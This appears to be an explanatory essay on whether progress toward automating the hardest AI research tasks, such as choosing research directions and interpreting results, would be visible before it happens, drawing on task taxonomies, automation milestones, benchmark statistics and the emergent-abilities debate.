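# How visible is progress on the hardest AI research tasks before they are automated?

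## What are the hardest AI research tasks, and what counts as automating them?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do some or all of that work. Researchers already have AI write code, read papers and generate training data, and AI companies hope to hand over much more, up to the decisions about what to study. Those decisions are harder to automate than coding, and progress in automating them is harder to see.

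Early notice matters because better AI systems could do better AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI can do every task in AI R&D, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They would improve model designs, training methods and data, the next models would be better researchers, and progress could keep speeding up even without more computer chips. Diminishing returns would slow this down, since researchers find the easy improvements first. So would the limited number of experiments a fixed stock of chips can run, and the months it may take to train each new model. From past efficiency gains, Forethought concludes that the feedback loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that the first fully automated systems could then produce far more advanced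 ones within months. The estimate rests on an economic model with many simplifying assumptions. But even a modest chance of such rapid change is a reason to look for early signs, because a government that learned of it afterwards would have very little time to respond.

### The research cycle

Suppose a team wants a language model that handles long documents at lower cost. Someone proposes changing attention, the part of the network that relates each word to the others, so that it computes only some of those relations. The team has to decide whether the idea is worth a month of work. If it is, someone plans the trial by deciding what size of model to start with, what to compare it against, and what result would make the team drop the idea. A researcher writes a rough working version and debugs it. Engineers may then rewrite it to run faster. Someone reserves the chips, submits the jobs, and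 monitors the runs for broken hardware or training problems.

When the results come in, they are rarely clear. The new model might be cheaper but worse at recalling details, and the cause could be the idea itself, a bug, or one badly chosen setting. Finally, somebody has to decide whether to include the change in the next large model, which costs far more than the trial.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, mapped most of this cycle from interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. An odd result during coding sends the researcher into a smaller cycle of guessing, testing and interpreting within the larger one, and one interviewee estimated about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Research judgement, which researchers often call "research taste", is the skill of choosing problems, designing informative experiments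 and interpreting unclear results. It matters most at the start and end of the cycle, but researchers also need it in the middle, whenever they have to guess why a run went wrong.

The time a research task takes is a poor guide to its importance. Six of the eight people Owen interviewed stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are vital to a project, but their accounts suggested that these take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging take up most of the day. An AI system could therefore do the work that occupies most of a researcher's time while people still make the choices that determine whether that work is worthwhile.

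### Epoch's task list and its scale

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a more detailed breakdown of AI research tasks, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It is named after O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse to describe AI research. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is an occupation whose first task is, roughly, to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve computers.

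Epoch AI's version has over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry on the list, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), names the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training and test runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that users see stable. Epoch split a task in two wherever AI might plausibly take over the parts at very different times. It divided tasks that call for taste more finely, because people disagree about those. One example is deciding whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

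Epoch's researchers then gave each task an automation level from 0 to 5, based on how far they think current AI automates it. The table paraphrases the levels and illustrates them with hypothetical examples, which are not Epoch's ratings.

| Level | What AI contributes | What that would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A research lead chooses which of two projects gets the chips without consulting a model |
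| 1 | Occasional convenience; the work itself stays the same | A researcher looking for a new project asks a model for related papers |
| 2 | A real speed-up on parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | An engineer hunting a bug asks a model for likely causes and tests each one |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | A model writes the code for each part of an experiment that a researcher has planned |
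| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | A model builds a dataset from a one-paragraph brief, and a researcher signs it off |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | A model spots a failed machine during a training run and restarts the run overnight |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective, and adding them up has deeper problems. Nobody knows which of the sixty-odd tasks AI must master before research speeds up sharply. Some tasks may disappear, because AI systems that share information in other ways have no need to write each other memos. And if future systems make progress by routes unlike human research, a list drawn from human work would miss it. For now the list is probably most useful as a check on other evidence. When a test score rises, for example, a reader can look up which parts of the job the test covers.

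### What makes a research task hard

People may call a research task hard because it takes a long time, because its result is slow or costly to check, or because nobody agrees on what a good result would be. These difficulties often occur together, but AI handles some of them much better than others.

Rewriting a mature training system to run faster can take a skilled engineer weeks, but people can check whether it worked by timing it. This makes it a verifiable task, one whose result people can check quickly, cheaply and reliably, for example by running a test. Much prototype coding is also verifiable, as is fixing a reproducible bug. Watching a training run takes a long time only because the run does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty in terms of task length. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a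 stated success rate, usually 50%.

Deciding what to scale up may take only an afternoon. A small trial gives some evidence about whether the decision is right, but only the large run can confirm it, and by then the company has spent the money. A choice of research direction takes even longer to check. It may take months or years to pay off, and the rejected directions usually never produce results to compare with it.

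Other tasks have no definite answer to check against. Two good researchers can disagree about whether a graph supports the hypothesis, or whether the question was interesting. Designing a new test for AI systems is one such task. When METR asked models to do it, its own researchers had to score the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Analysing results is a mixture, because there is a definite answer to whether a bug caused an odd number, but often none to what the number means for the project.

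Choosing what to work on and running a research programme both have all of these difficulties. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning one small model with coordinating five projects in a million lines of code without a clear criterion of success.

The distinction between verifiable tasks and research judgement matters because companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs a way to recognise success. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that the method works less well when nobody can define success clearly or confirm it quickly, as with the choice of a new research direction. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the same may not be true of tasks whose answers are harder to check. Checkable tasks are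 also easier to test, so most of the evidence covers the areas where progress has probably been fastest.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen's interviews are now a historical record of which research tasks people in the field expected to be automated last. Each lasted an hour and covered the following five years. All eight participants expected automation to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Owen accordingly classed high-level planning and analysis as harder to automate, and prototype coding, debugging and monitoring runs as easier. Owen placed detailed experiment planning, performance engineering and organising large training runs in between, because opinions differed or the obstacles were unclear.

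The participants' reasons are still useful. Planning and analysis require long chains of reasoning in situations that a model has not met in training. Unreliable work has to be checked, and slow checking can use up the time saved. Some know-how barely appears in training data. One participant, for example, spent much of the working day on problems in large computing clusters that no research paper would mention. Another argued that researchers come to understand an experiment well enough to interpret it partly by writing the code themselves and noticing every decision along the way. If that is right, handing over the easy stages may make researchers worse at the hard ones.

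They agreed much less about pace. Two participants thought that AI agents would carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Two expected only a modest effect on AI R&D, and one participant's most optimistic upper limit was a 20–50% gain in productivity. The other four expected assistants to improve steadily but few tasks to be fully automated.

The predicted order of automation has held up better than the cautious predictions of its pace. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a test in which AI must rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later the test was saturated, meaning that strong models solved nearly all of it and it could no longer distinguish between them. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 METR still found models weaker on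 tasks that need judgement than on coding. However, eight people is a small sample, and companies may have produced the same order by training hardest on the work they could check.

### Partial, adequate and full automation

A researcher whose AI system writes all the code has automated part of the job. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much faster or more productively people work with AI than without it. According to some of the accounts Owen collected, capable agents might take over work that fills half of a researcher's hours. By arithmetic alone, eliminating those hours would only double the researcher's output, because the remaining work would take as long as before. One participant warned that the real effect could be much larger or smaller than an estimate based on hours.

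Full automation of AI R&D needs a different measure, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes one in *Six milestones for AI automation*. AI R&D is fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the threshold pretty arbitrary and places this milestone within a longer sequence.

*H* is the share of progress that a company would lose without its people, and *A* is the share it would lose without its AI systems. Cotra's "adequacy" arrives when *H* first drops below 100%, meaning that AI alone could make at least some progress. "Parity" arrives when *A* first exceeds *H*. "Supremacy" arrives when *H* turns negative, meaning that the company would make more progress without people, just as chess computers now play better without human help. *H* and *A* need not add up to 100%, because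 people and machines complement each other. For example, farming would probably lose well over 90% of its output without machinery, and all of it without people.

A company that would lose 80% of its progress without its staff and 60% without its AI is past adequacy but short of parity. If the loss without staff fell to 20%, the company would meet Cotra's definition of full automation, even though its staff still contributed something.

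Cotra applies the three levels to both AI research and AI production (the chips, factories and power plants behind it), which gives six milestones. In April 2026 Cotra thought research adequacy was very close and might already have passed, and expected it within a couple of years. Cotra expected parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. One forecaster with one view of the technology can therefore date "automation" anywhere from the recent past to about five years ahead, depending on the definition. Cotra writes that when a milestone seems only a few years off, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Surveys are also sensitive to wording. Owen cites one in which over half of researchers gave at least even odds that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, and notes that other phrasings of the question produced different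 results.

Nobody can observe these thresholds directly, because no company will dismiss its researchers just to test whether it has reached them. Adequacy is especially easy to miss because, as Cotra points out, no one would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. Full automation may also be too late a threshold to watch for. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion, on some definitions, could start well before it.

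### Which evidence fits which definition

There are five kinds of evidence on AI R&D automation. Task tests score an AI system on a defined piece of work, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) do in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models. Workplace studies look at people working with AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants randomly assigned to one of two models had eight hours of working time to make the same training script run faster. Developers' internal data include the share of AI R&D that AI performs, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* turns into an automation index. The overall pace of progress may show whether research has sped up, whether people or AI are doing it. Expert judgement, gathered through interviews, surveys,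 forecasts and workshops, fills gaps left by the other four. However, participants in a workshop reported by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Builds AI* found the existing evidence insufficient and warned that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

Outsiders may see only part of what a company knows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

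The definition of automation largely determines which family to consult. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. Two of its forecasters expected the first such system to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but the definition did not require it. One of their methods could therefore extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when it would reach a sufficient length and reliability. The same scenario's Superhuman AI Researcher is a system that can do the best human AI researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. That job includes research judgement, for which a trend in coding tasks is much weaker evidence.

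In a February 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic considered whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its answer mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

Judging whether AI has met Cotra's 25% threshold requires evidence about the pace of progress and how much a company's staff still contribute to it. A model could pass every coding test and still fall short if losing only the staff's work on choosing problems and interpreting results would slow the company by more than 25%.

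## Why might progress on the hardest tasks stay invisible until late?

Several generations of models can score zero on a test of whole research projects, even if each is much better than the last. When the score does rise, it may rise quickly. A long task has many steps, and multiplying the chances of success at each step is enough to produce this pattern. Small tests, bottlenecks in the research process and the way companies train models can also hide progress. But all of these explanations rest on assumptions, and there are good arguments that progress should show earlier.

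### Long chains of steps

Suppose a project takes *n* steps and an AI system completes each one with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the project, the system finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. In a 50-step project, a success rate of 90% per step gives a 0.5% chance of finishing, 95% gives 8%, and 99% gives 61%.

The table follows a hypothetical series of models, each of which makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

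| Success on one step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step project | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 97.5% | 88% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 98.75% | 94% | 53% | 55 steps |

The same steady improvement looks different in each column. On five-step tasks, the gains shrink from 26 percentage points to 6, as if progress were slowing. On the 50-step project, the score barely moves at first, then climbs by 20 points or more at a time. The length of task that a model completes half the time roughly doubles with every generation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the general formula for the length completed at a success rate *s*, ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), and warn that short tests can make progress seem to slow when it has not.

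Under the chain model, progress is hidden mainly from people who watch tasks of one fixed length. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by using tasks of many lengths. That is possible because programming tasks vary widely in length, but it is much less clear what a five-minute version of choosing a research direction would be.

The need for reliability adds a further delay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. On this model, the tasks that an agent completes 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

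Closing that gap takes about six doublings of the time horizon. Ord put the delay at roughly four years, assuming the horizon doubles every seven months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days, which would shorten the delay to a little over two years. A company that cannot cheaply check a piece of work needs high reliability before handing it to a model, so people may go on doing a task long after models first manage it.

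### Steps that affect one another

The steps in a real task are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired words with numbers. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one had less than a 50% chance of staying correct through 15 turns.

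Mistakes also led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn without writing out its reasoning, while the reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. In the chain model, a gain of that size would take four or five halvings of the error rate, but a new training method produced it at once.

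A step can also become harder because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model chains of arithmetic with either 24 or 48 steps, where the first 24 were identical. The model got all 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An evaluator who tested the parts of a project separately and multiplied the success rates would overestimate the chance of completing the whole project. Zhao's task is artificial, so the size of this effect in real research is unknown.

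When Zhao set the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, errors fell to the level of the short version. Splitting up a project may remove much of the added difficulty, as long as someone can check the result at each break.

Recovery from mistakes makes long projects easier than the simple chain suggests. Suppose a system fails 10% of its steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those failures. Then only 1% of steps ruin the project, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 61%, even though the system is no better at getting a step right the first time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs from an older and a newer model and found that the newer one adapted to mistakes much better, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled without clear feedback,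 which is usually missing in the parts of research that rely heavily on judgement.

Better recovery from errors would let some long projects succeed earlier, but it could also make the later rise steeper. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that once a system can notice and fix most of its own errors, each doubling of its time horizon is easier than the last. In early 2026, Redwood thought this was already happening on software tasks whose results are easy to check.

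In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which agents' failure rate fell as a task continued. A falling rate would make successes on very long tasks less rare. An agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 0.1% of the time on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. With the typical rate of decline that Hamilton estimated, it would succeed about 6% of the time, often enough for a moderately large test to detect.

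However, Zhao shows that we can't conclude from the data that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. The same curve would appear if some tasks were easier than others of the same length, even if the failure rate rose during every task. The first successes on long tasks would then come from the easier ones, and would be weak evidence about the harder ones.

### Too few attempts

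Even when a model can sometimes do a hard task, a small test may miss it. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of failing all 20 tasks in a test, if the tasks are independent. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of zero out of 20 is compatible with any true rate up to about 14%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator would need 59 tasks if the true rate were 5%, and 299 if it were 1%.

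This makes the jump in scores that long chains of steps produce look sharper. On 20 projects of 50 steps each, a model with 90% success per step would score zero about nine times in ten, while a model with 95% success per step would score zero only one time in five.

Few evaluators would have the resources to run 299 research projects that each take weeks and need an expert to mark them. Toner and colleagues add that realistic tests of high-level research would need codebases, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies own most of this material, and what is public may already be in the models' training data.

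Repeating the same tasks is cheaper but helps less than it seems to. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that repeated runs of one model on one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If a model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, the evaluator learns nothing new from extra runs and would need new tasks.

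Partial credit is a more promising remedy. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels to a judge. Each model had three attempts, and the author checked every attempt against 14 requirements. Under pass-or-fail grading, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier.

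This is good evidence that a pass mark can hide progress, a possibility at the centre of the debate on "emergent" abilities. But it comes from one task with a known answer. The list of requirements came from an existing experiment, and nobody can write such a list for a research direction that no one has tried. Partial credit can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-4.1 and o3 produced code that looked mostly correct but contained errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate when they should have competed. An attempt like that can meet many of the requirements and still give a worthless result.

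### The last tenth of the work

Research consists of many kinds of work, and speeding up one kind does not speed up the rest. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole goes 1/((1−*s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which originally described, in 1967, how much a computer gains by doing parts of a job in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI, and treats the novel part of a task as the part that does not speed up.

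Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people. With half the work automated, research goes about twice as fast. With 90% automated it goes about nine times as fast, and with all of it automated, 100 times as fast. Automating the last tenth therefore adds more speed than automating the first nine tenths. If that last tenth is research judgement, an observer would see research speed up considerably and still badly underestimate the speedup to come.

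The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people with faster tools often change what they do. A team that is short of good ideas could test forty variants of a mediocre one. Redwood Research did something similar when it used AI agents on small safety research projects, often making up for the agents' poor judgement by having them work much more thoroughly.

Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, a project needs every task in fixed proportions, but at higher values, extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of research tasks and AI labour is unlimited, output can rise to at most (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff would produce alone. The table compares Amdahl's law with this limit, and the last column uses Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61.

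| Share of work AI can do | Amdahl's law, AI 100 times faster | Upper limit, no substitution | Upper limit, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 100% | 100 times | none | none |

These limits assume unlimited AI labour, so they are far above what any company would reach soon. If AI labour amounted to 100 times the human staff and could do 90% of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula would give an increase of about 68 times. The value of σ is also very uncertain. Its baseline comes from a model of automation across the whole economy, and Tadepalli's range runs from 0 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks automated, the upper limit is 10 times if σ is 0 and more than 700,000 times if σ is 0.83.

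The last tasks to be automated hold back most of the acceleration until late if doing more of the other tasks can do little to make up for them. If it can do more, research could speed up dramatically while AI still failed every test of judgement, and anyone relying on those tests would be warned too late.

Factors other than judgement could also hold research back. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list a "lack of taste" in AI systems as one reason why human labour could be a bottleneck, alongside shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers' work can replace computing power. It concluded that computing power may remain a limit if progress depends on experiments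 at the scale of the largest models. In that case, AI could master research judgement without visibly speeding up progress much.

The list of tasks may also grow. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that progress requires new contributions that AI cannot yet make. AI would take over one task after another while people stayed as busy as before, and it would be hard to tell how much work was left.

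Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI cannot yet do. If half the work remained, two doublings would reduce it to 8% of the total. Outsiders could follow such a trend for years before automation. But the calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. That assumption fails for research judgement, because some of its hardest decisions take little time.

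### Training follows what companies can check

Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise success, so abilities without a clear reward get less direct training. They may lag until someone finds a way to reward them.

Easy checking helps in two ways, according to Redwood Research. During training, the company can tell which attempts to reward. Later, when the model is in use, it can write tests, run them and keep correcting its own output. In early 2026 Redwood estimated that models' time horizons were about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. It had expected them to be four times longer. It thought horizons were two or three times shorter on tasks drawn at random from the work inside AI companies than on METR's. Together, these estimates imply that horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on these easily checked tasks than on ordinary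 company work.

Redwood's own trials showed the same contrast. On two very large software projects, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task that people had already optimised well, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress. The agents were mostly held back by weak ideas and poor choices about which to pursue.

Redwood suspects that judgement improves mainly through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, where companies do not train it directly. It estimates that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, so judgement would improve slowly but fairly steadily. To catch up suddenly, judgement would need a new source of reward, such as a reliable way to train models on the whole path from an idea to its experimental result. The jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 shows that a new method can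 suddenly make models better at carrying out a known plan, but it is much weaker evidence that a new method could do the same for choosing the plan.

There are two further reasons to doubt a long lag followed by a jump. First, a task may look uncheckable only because current attempts at it are so bad. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, the earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that checking them against the 14 requirements would have shown little difference between them. Once models produced partial solutions, the same list separated better attempts from worse ones, and a company could have used it for training.

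The other argument concerns incentives. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Daniel Paleka argues that every serious AI company is already trying as hard as it can to automate AI research. Large, easy gains would be surprising at this point, so Paleka expects this work to be automated more steadily than other intellectual work. The argument is persuasive for tasks that companies already know how to train models to do. It is weaker for judgement, which may require a method that nobody has found yet.

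Tests, too, focus on what people can check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that existing evaluations of AI research cover only narrow tasks with verifiable results. Toner and colleagues describe research work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, generating ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they thought evidence about the highest rungs might appear only shortly before full automation. Forecasts have the same weakness. Epoch AI points out that the trends forecasters extend rely heavily on things that are easy to measure.

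### Research can speed up before AI is good at it

In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Paleka argues that failure on whole research projects is the wrong measure of whether AI is speeding up research. Training a model to recognise good ideas is difficult, but a company can move faster without doing so by automating the work between a researcher's idea and the result. Paleka's examples include turning rough instructions into code, learning what a particular researcher usually wants, launching experiments, finding bugs, spotting odd data and alerting researchers when a run goes wrong.

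Companies can train models for these jobs without any new discovery in machine learning. The jobs take up much of a researcher's day, and it is fairly clear how to produce and grade many examples of each. People also do these jobs at a keyboard, so a company can record its staff and train models to imitate them.

Amdahl's law limits how far this acceleration can go, unless faster results also improve the researcher's choices or extra experiments make up for weaker ideas. Paleka's title is therefore too strong. A model's failure at research is poor evidence about whether acceleration has begun, but some evidence about how far it can go before people become the bottleneck.

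How soon that happens depends on what sort of work produces most progress. Redwood Research thinks little of today's AI research is both easy to check and possible without new ideas, which suggests the bottleneck would come soon. But it also believes that much progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would speed up progress a lot.

Automating the surrounding work could also bring forward the automation of judgement itself. Remaining tasks that would take AI two more years to master at the normal pace of progress would take about five months if research were already going five times as fast. The feedback loop that Forethought describes does not require a sudden jump in ability, so the final steps could come too quickly for outsiders to respond even if every step were gradual.

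### Observations that would help decide

Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because both sides can explain away evidence against their view. People who expect slow progress can say the tasks AI has taken over were unusually easy to define, while people who expect fast progress can blame any remaining weakness on poor software tools. Observations will be more useful if both sides agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

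For long projects, visibility depends mainly on whether partial success comes well before full success. Zhao recommends that evaluators record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. They could also test the same early steps as a separate, shorter task. If checkpoint scores rose for a year before any project succeeded, better scoring would solve much of the visibility problem. If those scores stayed flat too, splitting up projects would give little warning. Evaluators could also measure how well agents recover from errors by planting a flaw, such as a subtle bug in the data, in a half-finished project and counting how often agents find and fix it. A fast-rising repair rate would be a reason to expect time horizons to lengthen quickly.

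A company could test whether AI labour can substitute for senior researchers or chips by giving some teams much more AI labour while keeping the other two fixed. It would then count the improvements that hold up in large-scale trials. If the extra labour produced few of them, either human judgement or computing power would be the bottleneck. Giving some of those teams more chips as well would help show which.

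To find out whether judgement depends on direct training, evaluators could keep a set of research decisions with known outcomes out of all training data and test each new model on them. Scores that rose along with coding ability would suggest gradual, general improvement. If scores stayed flat until a company began training on research decisions and then rose sharply, a late jump would be more plausible. Outsiders would need to know when the training changed to distinguish these two cases.

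Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb each rung of their ladder, as partial evidence of when it will reach the top. These times would be misleading if AI had climbed the lower rungs quickly only because that work was easy to check.

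## Has progress on hard tasks been sudden or gradual?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. They first argued about small skills, such as adding three-digit numbers. Since mid-2025, AI systems have also gone from solving almost none of the problems on several very hard tests to solving many or all of them. The intermediate scores show how much warning an outsider would have had.

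### The debate on emergent abilities

Language models get better at predicting text as developers make them larger and train them on more data. This improvement is smooth and predictable, but some skills have not followed that pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and then did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters.

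Another test required models to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training method was the cause. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested, so the long run of earlier failures had been poor evidence that the approach could not work.

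In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scoring had produced many of the jumps. If a model gets credit only when every digit of a sum is right, steady gains on each digit look like a sudden rise in the score. Progress on long chains of steps can look sudden for the same reason. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks with abrupt jumps, small models gave more and more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they had also found jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where no answer is partly correct. And they could not tell from the smooth rise in probability how large a model had to be before its score would rise.

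Later research partly supports both sides. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finer scoring smooths out some of the jumps, but others remain. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They could sometimes use the size of that shift to predict a jump in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The method needs training examples with known answers, which are scarce for decisions such as choosing a research direction.

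The broadest recent evidence favours gradual change. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O\*NET. They found that most progress was continuous and broad, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. However, they chose tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their sample probably leaves out many of the tasks on which models still score zero, where a late jump would be most likely.

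### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in one run that autumn, and eight across two runs.

The same post reports a sign of progress that came before the record score. Before GPT-5 Pro's runs, models had already solved eight problems at least once, and GPT-5 Pro solved one that no other model had. Models had therefore solved at least nine problems, or 19%, in at least one attempt.

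By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record at 38%. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*, a weaker source, lists 48% for a Google DeepMind system that coordinates AI agents on mathematical research, compared with 19% for the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. If those figures are right, a better set-up can raise a score as much as a new generation of models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the new model, which saturated the test.

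Models took fourteen months to go from solving the first few FrontierMath Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them. Someone who checked the record score every month would have seen it rise steeply through several intermediate values, but an observer who waited until models could solve about half the problems would have had much less time before they could solve nearly all of them. Even people who followed the scores closely underestimated how fast they would rise. In May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the best score at the end of the year would most likely be between 60% and 70%, and they gave a 4% chance to 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% four months later.

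OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, so its models could have learned the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence against this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had, although the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch also revised Tier 4 before the final score, so the 5% and the 97.6% were not measured on exactly the same set of problems.

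### The Remote Labor Index

Unlike FrontierMath, whose answers a computer can check, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests work such as architects' drawings, where a computer cannot reliably tell whether a client would accept the result. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. People compare each AI deliverable with the one a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

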